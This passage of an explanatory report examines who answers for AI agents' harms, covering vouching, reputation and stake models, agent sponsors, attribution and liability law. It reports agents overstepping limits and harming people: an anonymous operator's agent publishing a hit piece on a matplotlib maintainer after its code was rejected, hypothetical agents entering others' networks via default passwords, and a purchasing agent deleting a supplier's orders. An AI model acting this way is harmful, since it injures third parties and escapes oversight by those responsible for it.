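Liability also kept people away. Centres without it attracted more new members and were 13.7 percentage points less likely to close. Their new members reported less difficulty in making payments, which suggests that reliable borrowers had stayed out because they didn't want to pay other people's debts. Liability can also spread default. If the bank will refuse the whole group another loan because it can't cover one member's debt, members who could have repaid have less reason to.

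But group liability saved the bank some work. In a second trial, in villages where the bank was just starting to lend, default was again no higher without group liability. However, without it, loan officers spent about 90 minutes more a week on repayments at each centre, and some were reluctant to lend in certain villages when nobody would act as guarantor. Vouching can exclude people, but it can also give them opportunities. The Bangladeshi machinists with little schooling might not have been hired without a relative at the factory, though this doesn't help people who have no relative there.

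### Vouching for strangers online

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals publish them, has used endorsement since 2004. An author who wants to post in a field for the first time, and who doesn't qualify automatically, gets a code from the site and sends it to an established author in that field. The endorser must have posted a certain number of papers there in recent years. They should either know the author or look at the paper, but they aren't expected to check that it is correct. If they enter the code and approve, the author can submit, and moderators can still reject the paper.

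Until January 2026, a university email address was often enough to avoid needing a personal endorsement on arXiv. Since then, a first-time author has needed either an endorsement or both an institutional address and an earlier arXiv paper in the same field. An endorser who lets in bad authors can lose the right to endorse. That is a small loss, because endorsing is unpaid and mostly a favour, and the endorser can still post papers.

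Open-source software projects, which publish their code and accept changes from volunteers, have a similar problem now that anyone can use AI to produce a plausible contribution in a few minutes. In early 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released a tool called Vouch, which he built for his own project, Ghostty. The project keeps a public list of people someone has vouched for. A newcomer first explains what they would like to change, and if a maintainer (one of the people who run the project) approves, the maintainer adds them to the list with a short command. The tool can automatically close code submissions from anyone who isn't on the list. Maintainers can also denounce a person, which blocks them, and projects can use each other's lists.

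Vouch doesn't penalise the voucher automatically. A maintainer who admits a troublesome contributor has to deal with them, which is a real incentive to be careful, but so do other projects that rely on the same list, through no fault of their own. Neither system gives vouchers much power over the people they vouch for. A cousin can bring up an unpaid loan at dinner, while an endorser who has exchanged two emails with an author can do very little once the author is in. Online vouching therefore depends mainly on how well vouchers choose people, which is the part of vouching that the South African and Bangladeshi evidence supports least.

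Vouching systems are also easy to cheat. Friends can endorse each other, and one person can run several accounts that praise one another. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work on the tool, earned enough trust to publish new versions, and then planted the backdoor. Other accounts, which nobody has linked to real people, had pressed the tired maintainer to accept more help. Because Jia Tan's work before the backdoor was good, a careful voucher would probably have approved of them too.

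An endorser can also sell approvals, and one who is about to retire risks little by doing so because they will soon have little use for the right to endorse. Heavier penalties would discourage this, but they would also make honest endorsers more cautious. An endorser who helps a stranger gains almost nothing if the paper is good and could be punished if it is bad. The safest policy is therefore to endorse only one's own students, but then talented outsiders without contacts have nobody to ask.

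### Reputation when an operator can start again

Jia Tan gave up a good reputation for a single attack. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice for the operator of an AI agent. In each period, the operator can do honest work for a fee or steal part of the money that customers have entrusted to the agent. If it steals, it pays to re-enter the market under a new identity. A better reputation brings in more business, so the operator has more future fees to lose by stealing, but also more money to steal. When the second effect is larger, the most trusted agents pose the greatest risk.

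Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call a setting "open" when agents operate through public infrastructure with no central authority. Operators can start again under a new agent identity most easily in open settings, because nobody can ban them. Even a permanent public record of an agent's work, such as the registries on some blockchains, is attached to the agent's identity and may not reveal who runs it. Linking the agent to a known firm would help, because the firm's name stays the same when the agent's identity changes.

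Gatta and colleagues can solve the model exactly in a simplified case where reputations never change except when an operator cheats and starts again. The operator compares two sums:

- Staying honest: (f − aκ)v / (1 − β)
- Cheating once: (θ − κ)v − R + β(f − aκ)v₀ / (1 − β)

v is the money the agent handles each period, f is the fee, and θ is the share the operator can steal. R is the cost of re-entering the market, and v₀ is the amount a new identity handles. A dollar next period is worth β dollars today. The operator deposits a fraction κ of the money handled as a stake, which it loses if it cheats, and a is the cost per period of locking up a dollar. The second sum assumes the operator is honest after re-entering, which is its best choice with the numbers below.

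Scaled so that the busiest agent handles $100,000 a period, the paper's standard settings are a 6 percent fee, a 70 percent stealable share, a $5,000 re-entry cost and $1,000 of business for a new identity. One of its experiments also sets β to 0.9 and a to 3 percent.

An honest operator whose agent handles $80,000 earns $4,800 a period, and that future income is worth $48,000 today. By cheating, the operator takes $56,000, pays $5,000 to return under a new name, and then earns income worth $540 today. The total is $51,540, which is $3,540 more than honesty brings in. For an agent handling $30,000, honesty is worth $18,000 and cheating $16,540. Cheating becomes more profitable above about $44,600, so customers lose their money to the well-known agent but are safe with the lesser-known one.

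Starting again is a harsh punishment in this case because the new identity never grows beyond $1,000 of business. If the operator could immediately regain its $80,000 of business for $5,000, it would make $51,000 by cheating every period, compared with $4,800 by staying honest.

Requiring a voucher for each new identity would raise the cost of coming back. With these numbers, an extra $3,540 would be enough to keep the $80,000 agent honest. But if somebody sells endorsements for $200, the cost rises by only $200. A seller won't normally accept less than they expect to lose by selling. Since the operator needs only one endorsement, the price depends on the voucher with the least to lose, even if all the others are careful.

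### What a stake adds, and when it backfires

A stake works like the escrowed reserves described earlier, except that here it grows with the amount of money the agent handles. The table shows the effect of a stake in the same example.

| Money handled | Stake | Cost of locked money per period | Value of honesty | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | none | – | $48,000 | $51,540 |
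| $80,000 | 10% | 3% | $45,600 | $43,513 |
| $40,000 | none | – | $24,000 | $23,540 |
| $40,000 | 10% | 15% | $18,000 | $19,405 |

With a stake of 10 percent, the operator of the $80,000 agent prefers to be honest, and about 8 percent would be enough for an agent of any size. Such a small stake can deter a theft of 70 percent because the operator also has future fees to lose. If the operator cared only about the current period, the stake on the largest agent would have to be about 61 percent. Reputation and a stake therefore work much better together than either does alone.

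In the last two rows, requiring a stake turns an honest operator into a dishonest one. Without a stake, honesty is worth slightly more than cheating to the operator of the $40,000 agent. If the operator has to deposit $4,000, and locked money costs it 15 percent a period, perhaps because it borrows at a high rate, the stake lowers the value of cheating by about $4,100 and the value of honesty by $6,000. Honesty loses more because an honest operator pays to keep the deposit locked every period, while a cheat loses the deposit once.

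Gatta and colleagues rule this out by assuming that locking up a dollar costs less than the fee on a dollar of business. Under that assumption, they prove that in the simplified case a larger stake never makes cheating the better choice for an operator that would otherwise be honest. They mention that an excessive stake might be self-defeating if the assumption doesn't hold, but leave the question for later work. The example suggests that the danger is greatest for small operators that can't borrow cheaply, and whoever holds the deposit could reduce that danger by paying interest on it. The paper also finds a milder drawback, which applies even to operators who would never steal. A larger stake makes extra business less profitable, so operators have less reason to spend money on good service.

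The model also assumes that cheating is always detected and that the operator always loses its deposit as a result. If cheats keep their deposits half the time, deposits have to be about twice as large to deter cheating as well, and honest operators pay for the increase.

A stake of this kind suits theft from customers, because an agent can steal no more than the money it handles. It suits the wholesaler's purchasing agent badly, because the harm can far exceed the stake. If that agent handled $50,000 of orders a period, a 10 percent stake would be $5,000, but the supplier whose orders it deleted lost $10 million. Unlike an anonymous operator, the wholesaler has a reputation to protect, and a trading partner who vouched for it could threaten to withdraw its recommendation. This would help only if the partner kept watching after the agent was admitted and had some influence over the wholesaler,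 since the agent itself has no relatives whose embarrassment would restrain it.

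## Naming a responsible person for each AI agent

The risk of losing a deposit or a good reputation can restrain a sponsor only if outsiders can find out whose agent did the damage. Medieval justices could fine a township because they knew where the fugitives had lived. It can be hard to establish whose software agent did the damage, even for the person whose request led to it.

### Tracing an action to a person

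*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the term "thin identity" for a link between an AI's actions and the human it acts for. In its example, set in 2030, a householder accepts his Claude app's offer to improve his slow internet connection. The app starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a network service built on GPT-7. A group of small, cheap Qwen agents tests his router and nearby access points, and the household's Alexa coordinates the work. Alexa offers to show him the technical details, but he declines. Three months later, two FBI agents come to his door because his network has been using default passwords to connect through other people's access points, including a defence contractor's.

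He asks Claude to investigate, and it finds that the Qwen agents had consulted an outside mapping service called MeshBoost and passed data back to the others. Something identifying itself as a particular build of Claude then approved one of the routes. MeshBoost says it only relayed users' data, the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody says the build of Claude is theirs.

Any one of these gaps could defeat an investigation. A temporary copy's memory may be lost when it shuts down. An outside service keeps its own records, which the householder has no obvious right to see. A name in a log proves little, because a program can use any name. Arbel and colleagues suggest a possible explanation in which a stranger had set GPT-7 to hijack home networks through "optimization" services, and an innocent Claude fell into the trap. In that version, the householder did almost nothing wrong, but he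 is the only person whose address is known.

The story is invented, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about current designs. According to the paper, responsibility for what agents do is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable, especially when one agent triggers another, and the systems lack basic features such as verifiable identity.

Arbel and colleagues expect some of the confusion to be deliberate. People who make or use an agent risk being sued over it, so, other things being equal, they will prefer one that nobody can trace to them. The remedy would resemble the rules that make banks check who their customers are. But tracing an action only identifies a person, who may be abroad, dead or penniless. Partly for that reason, Arbel and colleagues also want the law to act on AIs directly, through an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AIs would run.

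### Sponsors in Microsoft's identity system

Inside a single company, an obvious first step is to list the agents and put a person's name next to each one. Microsoft sells a system that does roughly this. Entra is its software for managing logins and permissions, and Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents. Microsoft distinguishes three roles:

| Role | Required? | Typical holder | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
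| Owner | No | Developer or IT specialist | Change settings and passwords, switch a disabled agent back on, delete it permanently |
| Sponsor | Yes | Product manager or team lead | Request access, disable the agent, delete it in a way that others can reverse |
| Manager | No | Someone above the agent in the company's hierarchy | Request access |

Suppose the wholesaler sets up its purchasing agent in this system. A developer first makes a blueprint, a template for creating agents. The blueprint needs a sponsor, and so does each agent created from it. If an employee creates the agent through an application and names nobody, she becomes the sponsor. This default doesn't apply to administrators of the identity system, who would otherwise become responsible for many agents they knew nothing about. If a program creates the agent with no employee involved, the program has to name a sponsor.

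When the agent needs to use the ordering system, the sponsor requests access and gives a business reason. Later she takes part in access reviews, which check whether the agent still needs its permissions, and she decides whether to keep the agent. If it behaves strangely, she judges whether the behaviour is expected and can authorise suspending the agent. According to Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*, her manager automatically becomes the sponsor when she leaves the company. Microsoft also supplies workflow templates that make this transfer and notify managers and co-sponsors. The agent therefore always has a sponsor, though the new one may not have heard of it before.

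These duties are all administrative and create no legal liability. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* calls sponsors "accountable" for an agent's purpose and access, but they are accountable only to their own employer. An entry in Entra doesn't make the employee liable to the supplier, or make the wholesaler pay for harm it wouldn't otherwise have to pay for. It might help the supplier prove negligence, for example by showing that the wholesaler had put someone in charge who then ignored warnings. But the supplier can't simply look up the name, because the list is in the wholesaler's system.

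Naming a sponsor also may not identify a single responsible person. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, whose members all have a sponsor's powers. If the sponsor is the whole purchasing department, each buyer may assume that a colleague is watching the agent.

### How often agents identify themselves to outsiders

An outsider's best clue to who is responsible for an agent is often what the agent sends to websites. Web Bot Auth is a technical standard that lets an agent sign its requests so that websites can check which agent product sent them. Few requests are signed. *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (Hinton, 2026) reports Arkose Labs figures for July to September 2026, when only 2.3 percent of the agent sessions that Arkose considered legitimate had a verified signature.

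Arkose sells protection against bots and fraud, so it benefits if websites believe they can't tell who is visiting. Its figures come from its own customers' logins, registrations and checkouts. It decides which sessions count as legitimate, and it publishes percentages without the underlying numbers. But even if the true share of signed sessions were ten times higher than Arkose reports, more than three quarters of sessions would still be unsigned.

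ChatGPT agent signed 78.4 percent of its sessions, and no other agent signed at a significant scale. This is some evidence that companies do not always prefer to be untraceable. OpenAI may have decided that websites would be more likely to admit an agent they could recognise. But another product, Instinct, keeps changing the technical details that websites use to recognise a device, as attackers do. Arkose linked none of Instinct's sessions to an attack, so the changes may be meant to avoid blocking, but they also make the agent harder to trace.

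An investigator can use a signature to identify the company that operates an agent, but not the user who gave it the task. Arkose's chief executive, Kevin Gosschalk, told Hinton that a website also needs proof that a particular customer delegated the task. He said the business usually bears the loss when someone misuses an agent, and that uncertainty about the law has made some companies less willing to let agents log in. Meta plans to encrypt users' conversations with its agent, Muse, so that even Meta can't read their instructions. This protects users' privacy, but Meta won't be able to tell an injured outsider what the user asked for.

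### An agent with an anonymous operator

In February 2026, an AI agent with no named sponsor published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free graph-drawing program downloaded about 130 million times a month. According to Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), the project was receiving so much poor AI-generated code that it required a human who understood each contribution. When an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement, Shambaugh closed the request. The agent behind the account replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026).

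Shambaugh had only an account name. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online. In mid-February, The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the operator had come forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated machine and switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything it was doing. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

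The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account, puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the post without instructions, 20 percent that the operator directed it, and 5 percent that a human was pretending to be an AI. If the operator directed the post, this looks like an ordinary defamation case, but otherwise Shambaugh might have to argue that the operator was careless. He would need a defendant for either claim. An American plaintiff can sue an unnamed person and ask a court to make a website hand over account details, but this costs money, and the details may lead only to a throwaway email address. In the end, Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped posting on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. The operator never explained why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack.

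Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, classifies agents as the law classifies dogs and their wild relatives, by how dangerous they are and whether they have a responsible owner. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), an airline's chatbot that offers an unauthorised discount is a Pomeranian, because it does little harm and the customer knows whom to sue. He calls the agent that attacked Shambaugh a fox, because it is not very dangerous but nobody owns it or can control it.

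The operator's own account doesn't support this description. Someone had set the agent up, was exchanging messages with it, and told it after the attack that it should "act more professional". The agent had an operator, but nothing identified that person. Weinstock proposes a tag that identifies an agent's owner, and a bank's website could refuse to let in an agent without one. A tag would have helped Shambaugh a good deal, since he could have written to the operator on the first day. It would do nothing about an agent that really has been abandoned, such as one forgotten and still running after its task has ended, unless somebody kept the tag up to date.

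Requiring tags has a drawback, because many honest people contribute to free software under false names. A website could instead keep the operator's real name private and release it only after a serious complaint, much as the authorities do with the names of car owners, who are publicly identified only by number plate. A website held responsible for unsponsored agents, as a medieval township was for men outside a tithing, would probably start requiring sponsors quickly, though it might also shut out many harmless agents.

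### The moral crumple zone

Naming a responsible person gives people someone to contact, but that person may not be the one who should answer for the harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

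One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made a serious mistake, but managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the trouble.

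Official rules can produce the same result. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot on Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, met that standard, so under the rules only the pilots could have malfunctioned. Yet research on automation has long shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly after hours of watching a machine.

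In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The local police chief initially said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver was later convicted of endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. But Uber, not the driver, settled with the victim's family. The person who is blamed and the party that pays can be different, and Elish says her subject is perceived blame, not legal liability.

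She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. By the time the public learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The comparison suggests that operators are most at risk of unfair blame when the public wants an explanation before anyone has investigated, though a handful of famous accidents can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

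### What the 2026 studies add

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, found a milder version of the problem in everyday work. They interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who used AI systems regularly. The doctors could overrule the software. Workers in some of the management jobs could depart from its recommendations but had to justify doing so. The bankers had the least power. A system approved or refused each loan, and they had to explain the result to the customer. Lee and colleagues call such a worker the "explainer-of-record". One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and he could offer nothing but an apology. Others knew of bankruptcies that followed a medical crisis or a natural disaster, but had few ways to get the system to take this into account.

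A sample of sixteen people chosen for contrast can't show how common this is, and explaining a refusal to a customer is much less serious than facing criminal charges. But the bankers had to answer for decisions they hadn't made, even without an accident. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, published in *Harvard Business Review*. That study also found that employers expected workers to defend AI decisions they hadn't made.

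An article on AIhub argues that the person in the crumple zone also prevents most failures by constantly correcting the AI, which then gets the credit for being reliable. If this is right, a company that looks only at its accident record will underestimate how much it depends on these people, and may assign one of them far too many agents.

Advice to companies can make matters worse. SmarterArticles reports that 72 percent of a panel of 29 experts, convened by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group, agreed that governance would fail if it treated agents as autonomous decision makers. The article on the panel recommended naming a human accountable for every decision, but also spreading responsibility across the developer, the deployer and the people who defined the agent's task. A company can in principle do both, but because it can name someone in a minute and may need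 months to work out who controls what, it can easily stop after the first step.

### What a named sponsor needs

A company can largely answer Elish's objection by giving the sponsor the power to stop the agent, enough information to know when to stop it, and enough time to act, and by keeping the liability itself.

A sponsor needs to be able to keep an agent stopped even when colleagues object. An Entra sponsor can disable an agent, but its technical owner can switch it back on, much as the Navy Yard shooter's employer restored his access two days after cancelling it. To protect the sponsor from colleagues who want orders to continue, the company could let only someone outside the business team restart a suspended agent. Good records don't replace this power. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that, without the ability to intervene, a system for tracing what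 agents did is useful only for investigating afterwards.

The information has to come from a source other than the agent's own explanations. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) dismisses these as after-the-fact stories and recommends records that the surrounding computer system makes at the time. An automatic alert that the purchasing agent had tried a password it wasn't assigned would be much more useful to the sponsor than the agent's weekly summary of orders. Microsoft expects sponsors to know an agent's business purpose, not its settings, so a sponsor who is a buyer will need a technical colleague to help them understand the alert.

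Time is probably the hardest condition to meet, because software can delete a supplier's orders faster than anyone can read an alert. The practical solution is to make the agent wait for approval before it does anything that is hard to reverse, and to stop it automatically if it breaks certain rules. The sponsor also needs enough time to review those approvals. Someone with 40 agents and two hours a week can spend only three minutes a week on each. If approvals come too quickly to read, the sponsor is in the same position as the Uber driver, responsible for a system they can't properly supervise.

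Meeting these conditions won't necessarily change whom people blame. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which participants oversaw an AI system while software limited their choices to six, four, two or one. Participants didn't assign more responsibility to the AI or its developer when they had fewer choices. A company therefore shouldn't assume that others will recognise how little its sponsor could do, and should record the limits of the sponsor's authority before anything goes wrong.

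Liability should stay with the organisation, and some current proposals and contracts are too vague about this. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* recommends strict liability and places responsibility on "the humans who configure the operational parameters". This would help victims if it means the company, but if it means the employee who filled in the settings page, it shifts the blame from one employee to another. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service it examined treat an agent's actions as the user's own, however much the agent did by itself. In a firm, the customer is normally the employer, but a freelancer who accepts such terms has no one to share the loss with.

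The company should also promise in writing not to recover damages from a sponsor who acted honestly. It can still discipline her for how she used the power she had, which gives her a reason to keep paying attention. She deserves some of the blame if she saw an alert at nine in the morning and left the agent running until lunch, but not if the agent did all its damage in a minute while she was asleep.

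Making her pay would do little for the supplier anyway, since savings of $40,000 would cover only 0.4 percent of its $10 million loss. Her name helps the supplier mainly by leading it to the wholesaler.

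## What courts, statutes and contracts now make AI deployers pay for

Even after the supplier learns that the agent belonged to the wholesaler, it needs a legal ground for making the wholesaler pay. As of December 2026, Canada, the United States, the European Union and Singapore have no general rule that a company must pay for whatever its AI agent does. Victims have to bring their claims under older law, and they have done best against companies whose software gave false information in the company's name.

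### What the courts have decided

In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that he could buy a ticket straight away and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's real policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, as Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability*. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for the airline's own careless statement, so it didn't have to decide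 whether a chatbot can be a legal agent. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

A German court reached a similar result in June 2026 about the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. Google argued that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court held Google liable anyway, describing the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". A search engine that only lists other people's pages can point to whoever wrote them, but Google's software composes new sentences, so Google had no other author to blame and answered for the summaries as its own statements. If the ruling stands, it could be expensive for Google. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, but the true number is lower because he assumes that every search displays one.

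*Mobley v. Workday* involves a legal agent, but the agent is a company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software. He sued Workday, not the employers. American discrimination statutes treat an employer's agent as an employer, and in 2024 a federal judge let his claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated the job of screening and rejecting applicants to Workday. In 2025 she let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over. According to a June 2026 review by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the court had still only allowed claims to proceed, so Workday hadn't had to pay for discrimination. The firm also writes that Workday's tools could function as the employer's agent, but only Workday itself could be a legal agent. The theory depends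 on how these statutes define an employer, so it wouldn't help the victim of a break-in.

Amazon's case against Perplexity is closer to the wholesaler's because it also concerns entry into a computer system. Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the judge thought Amazon would probably succeed because Comet had each customer's permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity has appealed. Like Air Canada, Perplexity is answering for its own conduct, since it designed Comet to log in this way. None of these four companies has had to answer for software the way an employer answers for an employee.

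### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing, when sued over harm from the system, that the AI caused it autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was partly at fault.

Under AB 316, a warehouse whose AI-controlled forklift hits a visitor can't escape liability by arguing that the forklift chose its own route. But the law doesn't give victims a new claim, so the visitor must still prove that the warehouse was careless, unless some other law makes it strictly liable. The defense may have been weak even without AB 316, since Air Canada tried something like it and lost where no such statute applied.

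The statute also has no rule for dividing the loss when several companies' agents cause harm together. Srinivasan (2026) suggests three. Each developer could be liable for the whole loss, each could pay in proportion to its fault, or courts could presume that the developer of the agent coordinating the others is mainly responsible. The presumption would give a victim one obvious company to sue, but that company might be the wrong one. In the story of the householder whose agents used other people's access points, Alexa coordinated the work, but the trouble may well have started with an outside service.

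### What European law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product no matter how careful it was. Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that software now counts as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's European representative. A deployer isn't liable just for using a product, but a company that substantially changes a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service takes on the manufacturer's liability.

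Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for work. In Hennis's example, a sales team tells an agent to merge duplicate customer records, and the agent destroys a customer's history by merging two records that weren't duplicates. The company can't recover anything under the directive because the data was used for work. If the same fault had erased somebody's family photographs, the developer would have to pay.

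The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. This helps considerably with AI, because an ordinary person can't examine how it works.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The victim would have had to prove the fault first, so the proposal wouldn't have made a careful deployer pay. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so fault-based claims still depend on each country's law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on deployers of high-risk systems, such as assigning competent people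 to oversee them, but it doesn't give victims compensation.

### Guidance from Singapore and a warning from the FTC

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access before deploying it, make named people responsible for it, require human approval at important points, and test and monitor it. Organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do, but the framework is voluntary and gives victims no new claim. A court could still use it as evidence of what a careful company does. A wholesaler that gave its agent unlimited internet access would then find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

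Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that nobody asks what to do about a tool when it does what someone told it to do. He objected to describing agents as having wills of their own, and said that where companies had blamed runaway systems, later reviews of the records showed that the systems had followed instructions. Hennis points out that these were conference remarks, not a rule.

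Ferguson had earlier opposed an FTC case against Rytr, a writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan treats the September remarks as part of a shift in the administration's message. But the remarks are compatible with Ferguson's position on Rytr, because Rytr's customers would have chosen to write the fake reviews, while the recent incidents involved companies' own systems. If Ferguson sees the difference this way, the FTC is more likely to pursue a company over an agent it runs than over what its customers do with one.

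His comparison works less well when nobody asked for the harmful act. An instruction to buy parts cheaply doesn't include breaking into a supplier's system, and a court would have to decide whether the break-in was still part of the job, as courts do with employees. The lack of a human request is a bigger problem under hacking law. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to access a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks in and no human meant it to, there may be nobody who meets that requirement.

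### How contracts move the loss

The developer, deployer and user can agree by contract which of them will bear a loss. A cap limits how much one side can owe the other. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms, for example, set the cap at twelve months of fees, although vendors revise their terms and large customers often negotiate their own. An exclusion removes liability for whole categories of loss, such as lost profits. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims.

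Frankfurt Kurnit expects many of the first big disputes over AI agents to be between businesses and their vendors. A business can ask its vendor for an indemnity against unauthorised actions by the agent. The vendor may respond with a disclaimer, or agree only if a human reviews the agent's work. A deployer can easily lose its protection by failing to meet that condition. If the wholesaler promised that a buyer would approve every order and then let the agent run all night without approval, the developer could refuse to pay.

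Suppose the wholesaler pays the developer $200,000 a year, and the supplier has won a judgment for its full $10 million. The table shows who bears the loss under different contracts. The first row assumes that the developer broke its contract with the wholesaler, since otherwise the developer owes nothing.

| Whom the supplier sued | Contract between the two companies | Wholesaler bears | Developer bears |
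|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | Developer's liability capped at a year's fees | $9.8 million | $200,000 |
| Wholesaler | Developer indemnifies the wholesaler up to $3 million | $7 million | $3 million |
| Developer | Wholesaler indemnifies the developer without limit | $10 million | Nothing |

The supplier is owed $10 million in every row because it never agreed to a cap. If a cap applied to strangers, any two companies could sign away a third company's rights. Contracts don't bind regulators or injured consumers either, and the Product Liability Directive expressly prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

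But a contract can still affect how much the supplier collects. If the wholesaler has only $1 million, the supplier gets at most $1.2 million in the first row, even if the wholesaler hands over everything it recovers from the developer. In the third row, the supplier gets the full $10 million from the developer, which recovers $1 million from the wholesaler and bears the other $9 million. The supplier therefore benefits much more from a right to sue the developer than from a generous contract between the other two. Insurance could make up some of the difference if the wholesaler's policy doesn't exclude AI.

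Users have the least power to negotiate. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is working with OpenAI on agents that shop for people, will take responsibility when an agent buys something its user didn't want. Terms that treat the agent's actions as the user's own would make the user pay, unless consumer law overrides those terms.

### How Herbosch would divide the loss

Herbosch starts by asking who had a choice about using the AI. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool chose to rely on it, and can check its work or go back to the lawyer. If the developer had to cover all the client's losses, the client would have little reason to be careful. A cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car had no choice and probably didn't know AI was involved, so making the cyclist bear the loss wouldn't prevent any accidents.

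He would therefore let people like the cyclist claim from both the developer and the deployer. The developer would be strictly liable, except when the harm came from a deployer's informed choice or when the system greatly benefits people who don't pay for it. The deployer would be liable only for carelessness, but courts would expect more care the more it knew. A doctor who uses a simple, well-documented tool to classify scans would face something close to strict liability. The owner of an autonomous car would face a lower standard, because hardly anyone can foresee all the ways it might fail.

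The main argument for putting so much responsibility on the developer is that it knows the most about the system and can improve it for every customer at once. Customers can't compare risks that even the developer can't fully predict, so they can't reliably avoid bad tools, and developers therefore need the threat of a lawsuit. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to describe the system's limits honestly, because a well-informed deployer takes over part of the responsibility.

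Existing American law does this badly. Courts usually treat an AI system's mistakes as design flaws, so the victim bears the loss if the design was reasonable. The exclusion of purely financial losses also matters a lot, because they are probably the most common kind of loss from agents that do office work. One of Herbosch's remedies is to apply the design test more strictly. A court would compare the system with safer versions and, where a person could have done the job, with not using AI at all. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds gaps in the law, especially for the companies that develop models.

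Strict liability could discourage useful products. If autonomous cars reduce accidents, pedestrians benefit without paying the developer, but the developer still pays for every crash its cars cause. It might therefore sell fewer cars than would be good for everyone. Herbosch takes this concern seriously, but would spread the cost through compulsory insurance or public subsidies rather than leave it with the victim.

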